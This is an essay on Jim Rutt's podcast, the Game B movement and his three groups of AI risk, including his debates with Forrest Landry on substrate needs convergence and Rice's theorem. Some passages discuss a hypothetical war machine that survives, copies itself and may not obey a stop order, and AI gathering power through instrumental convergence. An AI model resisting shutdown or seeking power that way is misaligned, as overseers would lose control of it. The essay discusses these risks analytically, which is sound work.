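# Jim Rutt on AI risk: his podcast, Game B and his three kinds of danger

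## Jim Rutt, Game B and the podcast's conversations about AI

Jim Rutt (1953–2026) was an American technology executive who left business after the dot-com boom and spent the rest of his life on complexity science, social reform and AI. He chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems, and hosted an interview podcast called The Jim Rutt Show. He also helped found Game B, a loose movement of people looking for an alternative to the present social and economic order. In March 2023 he sorted the dangers of AI into three groups: a superintelligence with the wrong goals, people doing harm with the AI that already exists, and AI speeding up a civilisation already on its way to collapse. Many people outside his circle share the first two worries, but the third came out of Game B and depends on the belief that civilisation is heading for collapse.

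### Career

Rutt worked in online services from about 1980, and by some accounts he coined the term "snail mail" for paper mail. From 1992 to 1999 he helped lead the publisher Thomson's move onto the internet, according to Life Itself's interview *Jim Rutt*. He then ran Network Solutions, which operated the .com, .net and .org domain names, and negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign in 2000. His association with the Santa Fe Institute began in 2002, and he chaired it from 2009 to 2012, according to a short biography he wrote.

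Complexity science studies how simple parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the parts alone. Rutt said he learned modesty from it. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a podcast interview with the movement's two founders, he said that studying complex systems mostly teaches people how badly they predict them. This is a little hard to reconcile with his confidence that a whole civilisation was going to destroy itself.

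In his last years he also chaired the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which works on testable theories of consciousness in machines. He kept consciousness and intelligence strictly separate. In *Me on Liv Beoree's WinWin Podcast*, Rutt wrote that a bacterium is intelligent but lacks the architecture that gives a creature a unified conscious scene. He expected machine consciousness to resemble human consciousness about as closely as an industrial digester resembles a stomach.

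Doctors found that Rutt had brain cancer in late 2025 and gave him six to twelve months to live, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. He kept recording and kept writing a book about Game B. He died at home on 27 May 2026, aged 72, according to No Way Out's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)* (2026). Two more episodes of The Jim Rutt Show came out within a week of his death.

### Game A, and why Rutt thought it would end itself

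Rutt called the present social, political and economic order Game A. He thought it ran on competition and exponential growth and would therefore destroy itself. His doubts went back to 1994, when he was a senior executive at a multinational. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, he said he first saw that exponential growth on a finite planet was a bad idea in the long run, and then that the economic system drove that growth.

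The mechanism starts with investment. Money goes wherever it will return the most money, and this single signal coordinates behaviour across the whole economy. Rutt called it the money-on-money return loop. Finance needs the returns to keep compounding, so the economy has to keep growing, and from about 1925 companies increasingly manufactured needs instead of just serving them. He gave much of the credit for this to Edward Bernays, who brought psychology into advertising. (Rutt made Bernays Freud's son-in-law. He was a nephew.)

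Rutt compared the present with 1700, roughly when he thought Game A began, to show how far the growth had gone. The world then held 650 million people, each using about a tenth of the resources a person uses today, and he put humanity's impact at under 1% of its present level. His figures support that estimate. About 8 billion people are alive now, some twelve times as many, and each uses about ten times the resources, so total use has grown about 123-fold. That puts 1700 at 0.8% of today's level. Growth on that scale over 325 years averages roughly 1.5% a year, or a doubling every 47 years.

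This calculation doesn't show where the limit is. A 123-fold rise could have brought the planet to its limit or left room for another doubling or two. Multiplying population by use per person also leaves out how much damage each unit of use does, which technology can raise or lower. Rutt relied on other people's estimates for the claim that the limit has arrived. On Denizen he said, without naming a source, that the best evidence he had seen called for cutting what people take from the Earth by 80% in the United States, Canada and Australia and by perhaps 60% in Europe. (Both cuts end at the same level of use per person if a European now uses half as much as an American.)

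He accepted some kinds of growth. He thought an economy could keep improving through smaller chips and more capable software while digging up less material. His example was the iPhone, which he said does not impinge on nature "at all". That is too strong, since making a phone requires mines and factories, but the distinction between growth in material and growth in capability is reasonable.

Rutt used the idea of a multipolar trap to explain why countries don't slow their growth, and it matters for everything he later said about AI. In a multipolar trap, competition forces every party into harmful moves that none of them wants. His standard case was the arms race. In Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, he argued that strength in war has tracked strength in economics and technology since at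 least 1914, so a country whose growth falls behind also falls behind in arms. If India spends heavily on defence, Pakistan has to as well, and the same goes for China and the United States. The possibility of war is enough to keep each of them growing as fast as it can.

So ordinary peace is not enough to let anyone stop. Rutt wanted what he called "deep peace", in which no government even plans for war. Greenberg objected that any such arrangement has to survive the first party that cheats, and Rutt agreed. He suggested two safeguards. Governments would keep no secrets, and any citizen could inspect any building or document. Violators would face an agreed series of escalating sanctions, up to death. But rivals would have to open their arsenals to one another while they still feared one another, which is the same trap. Rutt admitted that he did not know how to reach deep peace.

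### What Game B was supposed to be

Jordan Hall, an entrepreneur and Game B's other founder, had a more theoretical account of where the trouble comes from, starting with group size. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that bands of hunter-gatherers seldom grew past about 150 people, which is also roughly how many others one person can keep track of. Hall argued on Denizen that below that number, everybody deals with everybody else repeatedly, so cheating gets punished and cooperation pays. Above it, people mostly meet strangers, and it makes sense for each of them to cheat first. Under Game A, people got around the limit with hierarchy, much as ants do, and larger societies absorbed smaller ones, then got into arms races with each other. Jenny Stefanotti, the host, pointed out that courts and laws exist to handle life among strangers. Hall replied, in effect, that such fixes scale for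 a while and then fail.

Game B would be a way of living at large scale without that ending. Rutt defined it as a new "civilization-level social operating system". It began with a 64-page paper that he circulated in 2012. A handful of readers flew to Staunton, Virginia, to discuss it, and they founded a political party with ten reforms, including a basic income. Over the following months they decided that the party was too narrow, and the broader project replaced it. The group, which never had more than about a hundred people, then split into factions. One camp wanted to redesign institutions and the other wanted people to work on themselves. Rutt closed the group down by declaring "spore mode", which meant that everyone was to take the ideas elsewhere and wait for better conditions. Interest revived around 2018, largely on Facebook and Twitter.

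Game B was never easy to define. Rowson (2026), a four-time guest who wrote an affectionate obituary, quoted the movement's wiki, which calls Game B a "memetic tag", meaning a shared label for many different experiments and pictures of a future civilisation. A reader commenting on the same obituary recalled a roast of Rutt at which everybody wanted to know what Game B was. Although Rutt had sent her money when she was in trouble, Laurenson (2026) wrote in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building* that the conversations were often so abstract that they exasperated her.

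The founders did not really dispute this. Rutt called Game B "large, amorphous and not sharply-defined" and thought that was healthy at an exploratory stage. Hall warned that definitions mislead people who want to stop thinking. This is partly right, because nobody could specify a civilisation in advance. But a proposal this loose is very hard to test or argue with. The one test available was the founding group itself, which went badly, and by Rutt's account its members had never discussed how to govern themselves.

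His remedy was for small communities to try different rules, such as full, partial or no economic equality, then trade with one another and copy whatever worked. *A Journey to GameB*, an online course adapted from an earlier essay, gives a rough timetable, with the first communities in 2021 or 2022, a few million people living outside Game A's authority by about 2045, and a mature civilisation of hundreds of millions by about 2090. Because the transition would take so long, anything that speeds up Game A is a problem, which is why AI troubled Rutt even where it worked as intended.

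### His vocabulary for AI

Rutt's terms for AI mostly follow those of Ben Goertzel, a researcher who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and came on the show in July 2019. Narrow AI works in a limited domain. Goertzel's example, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, was a chess program that plays at grandmaster level but cannot play Scrabble without reprogramming. AGI is about as capable as people across almost all tasks, including tasks unlike any its makers trained it for.

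Language models fit neither category well, and Rutt classified them inconsistently. On Clearer Thinking he placed them "in the middle", between narrow AI and early forms of AGI. But when he talked about misuse, he discussed them as narrow AI, along with facial recognition, using "narrow" to mean little more than "far short of AGI".

Superintelligence is a system that outperforms people at every cognitive task. Fast takeoff, or "foom", is the rapid passage from AGI to superintelligence as each system designs a smarter successor. In Rutt's example, someone builds an AI 1.1 times as capable as the smartest human and asks it to design a better one. The successor is 1.5 times as capable as the smartest human, the next is 3 times, then 9, then 100, and so on up to a million. In the worst case, the whole process takes six hours.

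In those figures, each designer improves on itself by a larger factor than the one before it did, which is a strong assumption. The early steps multiply ability by about 1.4, then 2, then 3, then 11. If the factors shrank instead, the process would slow down. In the same interview, Rutt gave a reason they might shrink, at least for language models. He estimated that eight times the resources produced only 2 to 2.5 times the capability. At the better of those rates, a hundredfold gain takes about 33,000 times the resources. Nobody can build that much hardware in six hours, so a takeoff in an afternoon would have to come from better designs. Rutt's example assumes that a clever enough machine would keep finding them, which is the main point of disagreement.

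### The AI episodes

AI was a recurring subject on the show from its first weeks almost to its last. The economist Robin Hanson talked about copying human brains into computers. Goertzel represented the people trying to build AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus those who thought the field was taking the wrong approach. Game B thinkers such as Hall and the philosopher Forrest Landry approached technology through questions about civilisation and its limits. Rutt himself consistently advocated complexity science, and in the index that The Jim Rutt Show (2019) published for the first Goertzel interview, the longest segment, at 18 minutes, is on AI in complex systems.

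In that interview, Rutt suggested to Goertzel, whom he admired, that brain copying was a poor bet because investors dislike all-or-nothing projects and software brings returns along the way. Goertzel replied that brain copying would bring intermediate rewards too, because better brain scanners would help to diagnose disease long before anyone could copy a mind. Rutt accepted this. Goertzel estimated that human-level AGI was five to thirty years away, between 2024 and 2049.

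They agreed about architecture. Goertzel's system, OpenCog, stores its knowledge in one large network of linked items, each with values for how likely it is to be true and how much attention it deserves. Several different programs work on this network at once. One reasons with probabilities, another evolves small programs by trial and selection, and neural networks handle perception. When one gets stuck, the others can detect where and help, which Goertzel called cognitive synergy. For instance, if the reasoning program stalls, the evolutionary program may produce a new idea.

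Rutt had extended the idea, saying that in people and animals the higher levels of the mind also send clues down to the early stages of vision. For example, a person who knows that the scene is a kitchen can more easily recognise a blurred object on the counter as a kettle. He saw little of this in the deep learning of the day. Goertzel agreed, and guessed that neural networks modelled roughly the first half second of perception well. He also predicted that their progress would slow, and that hybrids of neural networks and logic would be very big in three or four years.

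Marcus made a related case that November. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP25 Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* (2019) covered his book on the weaknesses of current systems, how narrow those systems were, and hybrid models that add explicit symbols and rules to neural networks. According to the show's notes, Rutt cited his own experience with war games as evidence of how limited machine learning was.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8 — Jordan “Greenhall” Hall*, Rutt happily admitted to stealing Hall's contrast between real thinking and the ping-pong of corporate conversation, which he thought left institutions unable to adapt to exponential change. He then brought up Hall's best-known claim, that the end of the current game was near.

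Goertzel returned in October 2022 for The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 072* (2022). He explained why he thought deep neural networks were unsuited to human-level AGI, and proposed three other routes, which imitate the mind at the level of cognition, the brain or chemistry. ChatGPT came out the following month. Goertzel's 2019 prediction had failed, since neural networks were still improving and the hybrids had not taken over. By January 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024), he and Rutt were discussing how to connect the new version of OpenCog to language models.

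### Why Rutt doubted that language models alone would become agents

Rutt was quicker than some of his guests to see how much had changed. On Clearer Thinking in June 2023, he predicted that language models would prove the biggest thing in technology since the personal computer, but he also thought people were reading far too much into them. He said they were simple feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, and that they had no logic, did not change themselves, and had almost no internal loops. His criticism reflects years of talk about cognitive synergy, and the features he found missing are more or less those that OpenCog had.

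He compared a language model to Broca's area, the part of the brain that produces speech, which nobody expects to run a life on its own. He was interested in the software that people were starting to build around the models, such as AutoGPT, which added short-term and long-term memory. He thought the next step was to add symbolic and evolutionary AI, and he expected the combination to be "fairly spectacular" even if language models never got better than GPT-4.

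Rutt was building a small example himself, a program to help screenwriters produce a first draft in days. The writer types a sentence or two about the film, and the model expands this into a synopsis. The program then gives the model the synopsis and requests sixteen scenes, which the writer would be able to edit before the model wrote the dialogue. Rutt planned to give each character scores for personality and a changing emotional state, so that raising one character's anxiety would alter the whole scene. Ordinary software would keep track of all this, and the language model would only do the writing.

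Greenberg noticed that the model was now working on its own output, which is the weak point in Rutt's argument. A single pass through the network has no loop, but a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and rereads what it has written before adding the next. When it can write out its reasoning, it can plan, check and backtrack. The agents of late 2026 are still language models inside software that supplies memory and tools, so Rutt was right about the overall structure. But the language models do far more of the thinking than a speech centre would, and the symbolic and evolutionary systems he expected to work alongside them have mostly turned out to be optional.

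In 2023, though, the doubt led Rutt to worry about the harm people could do with the AI systems they already had. He put the risk of a fast takeoff coming directly from a language model at zero, and he thought AGI was probably still some way off.

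## Three groups of AI risk, set out with Forrest Landry in March 2023

Rutt sorted AI risk into three groups over two conversations with Forrest Landry, a philosopher who had been on the show at least five times. They recorded the first on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Rutt says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* that he had read only bits of the GPT-4 paper, but that the exam results astonished him, including a score at the 90th percentile on a state bar exam. By the time they spoke again 17 days later, he had written four programs that used the model.

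In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Rutt complained that journalists weren't thinking clearly about AI, and compared them to a grandfather talking about rock and roll in 1959. He wanted people to stop confusing one danger with another. The distinction matters because the dangers need different remedies. For example, banning facial recognition would do nothing about a runaway superintelligence, and a police state could still use a superintelligence that was perfectly obedient.

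### Rutt's three groups

Rutt called the danger of a runaway superintelligence Yudkowskian risk, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that such a system would probably kill everyone. The scenario was a fast takeoff that leaves humanity dead by the end of the afternoon. Rutt had argued about this with Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson at a house in San Jose around 2004. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, Hanson a very slow one, and Rutt something in between. By 2023 Rutt believed a fast takeoff would come at some point, though not from a language model alone.

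Rutt thought machines could go far beyond people because human minds are so limited. Human working memory holds about four items, so someone reading a technical book keeps swapping ideas in and out and ends up with the gist. A machine with room for 270,000 items could hold the whole book at once. He also reasoned that evolution, which works by trial and error, had probably stopped just past the minimum for general intelligence. This is a good argument that much smarter minds are possible, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone will build one or what goals it will have.

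The second group was people doing bad things with narrow AI, which Rutt expected to cause trouble well before AGI. His main example was police surveillance in China. Existing technology could identify faces, track where everybody is, and send an officer to harass anyone whom an algorithm gives a 25% chance of joining a demonstration. He also imagined irresistible advertising copy, though he didn't know whether it was possible. In the earlier conversation, his examples had included a con man using GPT-4 to spread an invented religion, and autonomous tanks. He thought the tanks might be easier to build than self-driving cars because their makers would not care whom the tanks ran over.

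For the third group, Rutt supposed that regulators had stopped the worst misuse and that nobody had built a superintelligence. Companies and governments would still be caught in multipolar traps, and AI would let them do the harmful things they already do faster and on a larger scale. The AI would not need goals of its own, because a corporation already has the goal of maximising its profit.

### Where Landry drew the lines

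Landry accepted the first group but called it instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and resources, since these help with nearly everything. He called the second group inequity, because in each of Rutt's examples AI helps some people gain power over others, whether a state over its citizens, an advertiser over buyers, or a candidate over voters.

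He also put competitive acceleration under inequity, which is an awkward fit because everybody can lose in a multipolar trap. Two evenly matched armies, for example, can ruin each other without either gaining an advantage. Landry used football to explain this shared damage. When two teams play, he said, nobody worries about the turf, but when governments and giant companies compete, the turf is human culture and the living world, and they wreck it. He reserved his third category for the most extreme version of this, which he called substrate needs convergence.

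They also disagreed about which risk to deal with first. Rutt thought the misuse of narrow AI was more urgent. Landry agreed that such misuse could cause chaos within decades, but pointed out that civilisations come and go and that people might do better next time. He thought AGI would leave no next time for people or for any other creature.

### Substrate needs convergence

Landry's argument starts from maintenance and ends with the extinction of life:

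1. Machines wear out. Whoever replaces the parts will tend to choose versions that last longer or do more.
2. Machines that attract more upkeep, copies and resources become more common, even if nothing inside them wants to grow. Landry compared them to early cells. Plenty of cells may have lacked the ability to reproduce, but they left no descendants.
3. People speed this up, because companies and armies want better machines and automation saves money. They hand over design, manufacture and supply bit by bit. Chip factories already keep people out of the clean rooms as far as they can.
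4. Eventually the machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and nothing keeps their surroundings fit for people any more.
5. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making machines takes temperatures from about 500°C to above 1,500°C, and computers run best somewhere cold, dry and sterile. Life needs water and mild temperatures, so whatever suits the machines harms life.

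No step requires a highly intelligent machine. Landry said that the systems could be a tenth as smart as people. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an essay defending the idea, says that instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside the machine, while substrate needs convergence comes from selection outside it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

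To pin the argument down, Rutt asked Landry to imagine 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, only a few of which tend to expand. By 2100 those few would dominate. Landry confirmed that this was the argument. Rutt then proposed a ban on self-modification and on any growth that people had not directed. Landry replied that there were too many feedback loops to close, since each generation of AI helps build the tools for the next, and Rutt conceded that a capitalist economy would push the same way. Rutt next suggested turning off the electricity, and offered to found a crackpot religion that held electrons to be dangerous. Landry granted that this would work at first, but he thought the change would happen over two or three generations, too slowly for anyone to notice in time. People could try to block each feedback loop, he said, but some would leak, and the machines would keep whatever they gained.

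Selection of this kind is plausible, but Landry went much further and put the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years at at least 99.99%. Rutt had just read him other people's estimates, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to 90% or more for Yudkowsky. Landry said the others had left his argument out of their models.

Landry's near-certainty depends on one premise, that keeping such a system safe would take more control than any system can have. Readers of *What if alignment is not enough*, a summary of the argument, identified this as the main point of dispute. One objected that small errors need not build up, because engineers routinely add backups that cancel them. A defender pointed to Boeing, where layers of checks failed to stop a door coming off an aircraft in flight. That example shows only that controls sometimes fail, whereas Landry's argument requires failures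 to accumulate faster than anyone, including a superintelligence, can correct them. When a reader asked for the proof, another defender replied that there was no point in discussing the formal reasoning until people understood the argument's overall shape, which is a weak basis for 99.99% certainty.

A commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a longer defence, raised the related objection that a superintelligence which cared about people would notice the selection pressure and act against it. The reply was that no machine can track all the side effects of its own parts. That is probably true, but a machine would only have to track the side effects that matter.

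### Farms, foundries and who gets the proceeds

Rutt's own doubt was about scale. He said agriculture, a fairly low-tech business, had done most of the damage to nature so far, with roads and cities a distant second. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and all its data centres into 1,000. Together that is about 0.002% of the Earth's land.

Landry answered that pollution doesn't stay where the factory is, and that cities cause much of agriculture's damage because they create the demand for food. Both points are fair. He also claimed that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's in well under 400 years. The world uses about 19 trillion watts, and reaching the sun's surface temperature would take nearly two billion times as much. At 2.3% growth a year, that would take more than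 900 years, although the oceans would be close to boiling after about 440. Rutt replied that exponential growth stops when it has to, and that a cap on energy use per person could stop it earlier in this case.

They also argued about what happens when machines do all the work. Landry expected the economic value of humans to fall towards zero, leaving people with no power to restrain the machines. Rutt thought a world without work might be wonderful, and looked forward to playing the banjo. Landry reminded him of the Luddites, textile workers who lost out to machines while the factory owners kept the profits. Rutt proposed social ownership. He thought central planning had failed in the twentieth century because the calculations were too hard, but that AI might now manage them, with people deciding what they wanted and machines working out how to supply it. Landry asked how anyone would know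 that the planning system was still working for them. Rutt said they would have to watch it very carefully, which again raised the question of whether anyone can check what an AI will do.

### The dispute over Rice's theorem

To argue that nobody can, Landry relied mainly on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from the early 1950s. He introduced it by asking whether a security analyst could tell if a message from aliens was safe before anybody read it. Virus scanners face the same problem with every file.

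The theorem covers non-trivial behavioural properties. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of this kind.

The proof uses the halting problem: Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A program that runs forever and does nothing is assumed to be safe. If someone had a perfect safety checker, they could take any program and add an instruction to do something unsafe as soon as it finishes. The combined program would be unsafe exactly when the original one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there is no perfect checker.

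Landry went much further and said that, in the general case, nobody can establish that an AI will be even 10% aligned with human interests over even ten minutes. Safety would require people to know the system's inputs, model its internal workings, predict its outputs, judge them and block the bad ones. He thought people could do none of these things well enough to meet the standards regulators set for aircraft.

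In the first conversation, Rutt accepted the theorem as proof that no barrier could be perfect. In the second, he asked why that mattered. He had taken some civil engineering courses, where nobody could guarantee a bridge either, because no bridge would survive a magnitude 11 earthquake directly underneath it or a 500-mile-an-hour wind. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use, and he thought AI safety was the same sort of problem. Landry replied that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will behave, while AI developers have no such model and cannot even approximate the answer.

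Rutt then suggested testing. Send a language model a million test inputs, he said, and study the statistics of what comes out. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because an estimate is not a decision procedure for all programs. If a million random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. (For a system that answers a billion questions a day, this still allows 3,000 failures a day.)

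Landry mostly agreed, but pointed out that a model's outputs turn into its inputs. People publish articles about what ChatGPT wrote, and the next version trains on those articles. After enough rounds, the system and the world it works in have both changed, and the old tests no longer cover them. The testers also can't be sure they are measuring the right things. This was his best point in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

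The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it does not stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, just as a programmer can prove that a simple program always prints zero. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can decide alignment for an arbitrary model, but shows that people could build provably aligned systems from operations already proven to be aligned. It recommends building AI that way from the start. This is hard in practice because developers train today's large models instead of assembling them from proven parts, and nobody has a precise definition of "aligned" to prove.

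Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a stronger formal version of Landry's worry about change over time. He accepts that someone could verify a fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation may be impractically long. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safe one will still be safe after its next change. This result too covers systems in general, so a builder could still design a particular AI that rejects any change it cannot prove safe, though this would limit how freely it could improve. Competitors who skip the proofs would probably move faster, so whether anyone builds such a system depends more on the multipolar trap than on the mathematics.

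### How competition could lead to superintelligence

Rutt credited Landry with a point he had never noticed himself. Competition between companies and between armies with decent AI, nowhere near superintelligent, could lead them to build the runaway system of Yudkowskian risk, on purpose or by accident.

Landry used war as his example. In Ukraine, each side was trying to replace soldiers with machines. A machine that has to wait for orders loses to one that doesn't, so each side gives its machines more general instructions. A machine told to win the war must work out how, and surviving and copying itself would help in almost any war. By the time somebody orders it to stop, there may be a thousand copies, and the order may not carry the same weight as the original instruction. Rutt doubted that language models would develop goals of their own, but in this case armies have a reason to give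 machines those goals.

Rutt called this a second ratchet. If a sudden takeoff didn't happen, competition would keep tightening for decades or even centuries until one did. So estimating Yudkowskian risk requires looking at how hard the developers are competing, as well as at the technology.

Rutt responded to the race by signing the open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but his reason was a little odd. He didn't expect a pause, but he hoped that one would let open-source developers catch up and keep a few large companies from taking most of the gains. He thought language models could empower the periphery, his word for individuals, small firms and movements outside the dominant institutions, much as the personal computer had. That might well spread power more fairly, but it would also add competitors to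 the race, and a multipolar trap is harder to escape when more parties have to agree.

### Comparison with other classifications

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already described how AI could do harm without misuse or malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they added structural risk to the usual pair of accident and misuse. Their example was Europe's railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended, but some historians think that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start a war that few of them wanted. Changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk.

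Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided AI risks into four categories in 2023: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each of six risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one system or from several interacting. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

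| Rutt | Landry | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowskian risk | Instrumental convergence | Accident, in part | Rogue AIs | Sudden loss of control |
| Misuse of narrow AI | Inequity | Misuse | Malicious use | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence |
| Acceleration of harmful competition | Inequity | Structural risk | AI race | Geopolitical and environmental risk |
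| No group of its own | Substrate needs convergence | Ordinary accidents | Organisational risks | Gradual loss of control |

The bottom row shows what Rutt left out. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is neither a superintelligence nor a tool used by someone with bad intentions, and a careless laboratory doesn't fit his scheme either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a fatal Uber crash in 2018 in which the car detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Rutt could explain the competition, but his scheme had no obvious category for the disabled brake.

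His third group differs from structural risk because it assumes that civilisation was already failing before AI arrived. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might destabilise arrangements that otherwise hold, such as nuclear deterrence, if better sensors let one country find another's hidden missiles. Rutt thought AI could hasten civilisation's collapse simply by making companies and governments better at what they already do. For anyone who thinks civilisation is basically sound, his third group adds little to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described four years earlier.

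## The argument that AI speeds up a failing civilisation

Rutt said on Clearer Thinking in June 2023 that he took the third risk from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which tries to improve public discussion of global catastrophes. He argues that Game A is on course to destroy the living world and drives people crazy on the way. AI of every kind, including language models, speeds up Game A by helping companies bring out more products and market them better, and by making factories more efficient and supply chains smoother. In his view, this brings the collapse sooner and gives Game B less time to grow into a replacement.

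An ordinary economist would count every item on that list as a gain. The argument works only for someone who already believes that the economy is heading for disaster, and that belief makes almost any improvement look harmful.

### Schmachtenberger's own version

Schmachtenberger set out the argument himself in *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, a May 2023 conversation with host Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification. He used the word "metacrisis" for the many global dangers that share the same causes, from engineered pandemics to ruined soil. He counted a superintelligence with its own goals as one of these dangers, but called AI as a tool "an accelerant to all of them" rather than a separate danger.

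His reason was that AI improves other technologies. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help people design drones and viruses. It can also help with advertising, finance and the chips that run the next AI. A system built to search for medicines can also search for poisons with little extra work.

He also used mining to show how efficiency can do harm. If AI makes extraction cheaper, companies will dig deposits that were previously unprofitable, so total mining goes up even though each mine wastes less. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Hagens thought this effect mattered more than the electricity and water that AI uses directly. But greater efficiency doesn't always increase total use. If AI cuts the energy needed per tonne of metal by 20%, total energy use rises only if output grows by more than 25%.

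The two men disagreed about the underlying cause. Rutt blamed exponential growth and the financial returns that drive it. On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described growth as a by-product of people and institutions pursuing narrow goals and leaving others to bear the harm. Companies seek profit and armies seek security, and the whole system grows without anyone intending it. If he was right, stopping growth would not be enough, because an economy can pollute its rivers without growing.

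He also thought that adding more measures to GDP would not be enough, since a powerful enough optimiser would damage whatever those measures left out. He wanted decisions to rest on wisdom, which for him always included restraint, and he concluded that nobody could safely build increasingly general AI under capitalism or among rival states. Rutt never went that far, and he wanted more people to have AI.

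### From sixty years to thirty

Rutt put numbers on the argument in March 2024, in *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show for which he invited another podcaster to question him. He thought Game A might have as long as 60 years before it stumbled into something that ended it, such as overheating the planet or accidentally releasing a virus that killed half the people it infected. If AI made everything happen twice as fast, there might be only 30 years left.

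He called the 60 years "a rough guess", and he had no model behind it. The halving was also a supposition. He did give two examples of things speeding up. The first was Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI and had just announced a new design called Blackwell. The chips were cheaper and more powerful, and they came with tools to help Nvidia's suppliers design components and its customers design data centres. Rutt called this a triple speed-up. The second was his screenwriting program, which he said he had written at least three times faster with ChatGPT's help. He expected people to now automate many things that had not been worth the trouble.

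Both examples come from computing, and their effect on other work depends on how much of that work is computing. Suppose programming takes up 5% of the time needed to bring a product to market. Tripling its speed shortens the whole job by just over 3%. Coding agents have since gone well past a threefold speedup, but even instant programming would save only 5%. To halve the total time, AI would also have to speed up the digging, building, testing and shipping.

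The dangers in Rutt's 60 years don't all speed up for the same reasons either. Warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, so faster economic growth speeds it up if the economy still burns fossil fuels. Engineering a virus takes knowledge and equipment, and AI could bring that closer without any economic growth.

Still, the guess is interesting next to Game B's own timetable. Sixty years from 2024 is 2084, and thirty is 2054. *A Journey to GameB* expected a few million people to be living outside Game A's authority by about 2045, and a mature civilisation by about 2090. So even on the longer estimate, Game A could fail about six years before its replacement was ready. On the shorter one, it would fail while Game B was still about the size of a small country. (All of these dates are guesses, so the six years mean little.)

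### Planetary limits and economic growth

There is good evidence that the present economy is damaging the systems it depends on. The planetary boundaries framework sets limits for nine of them, including the climate, fresh water and the flow of nutrients from fertiliser. The risk of large and lasting damage rises beyond each limit. Katherine Richardson and colleagues found in 2023 that people had crossed six. The *Planetary Health Check 2025*, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added ocean acidification as the seventh. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles were still within their global limits.

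This is better support for Rutt's first premise than his own comparison with 1700, but it doesn't give a date. Richardson compared the boundaries to blood pressure, where a high reading means a heart attack is more likely but not when it will happen. People had also crossed six of the boundaries before language models could have contributed much.

The effort to save the ozone layer also counts against the idea that Game A can't correct itself. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and the layer is slowly recovering. They escaped a multipolar trap, but it was an easy one because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach, whereas fossil fuels are much harder to replace.

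Rutt's other premise, that AI is speeding up the whole economy, is harder to establish. If AI raised a country's output by a total of 0.5%, for example, that would equal three months of growth at 2% a year, and would hardly change the date of a collapse 60 years away. To double the economy's speed, AI would have to raise growth to about 4% a year and keep it there. A burst of spending on data centres wouldn't do that by itself. Rutt's argument is about factories and marketing getting better, so it depends on lasting gains in productivity.

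GDP wouldn't reflect some of what worried Rutt, though. When a country imports the equipment for its data centres, the mining and manufacturing happen abroad and don't count towards its GDP. A laboratory could also design a dangerous virus without noticeably raising GDP.

### Whether reform could keep up

The argument works only if AI speeds up collapse more than it speeds up reform, a premise Rutt didn't spell out. Suppose, as an illustration, that collapse is 60 years away and reform needs 50. If AI doubles the speed of both, collapse comes in 30 years and reform takes 25, so reform still finishes first. If reform would have come too late without AI, doubling both speeds doesn't change that, so AI isn't to blame for the failure.

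There is a decent case for that premise. Suppose half of the 50 years is work that nobody can speed up. AI doubles the speed of the other half, which now takes 12.5 years, but the slow half still takes 25. Reform then takes 37.5 years and arrives 7.5 years too late.

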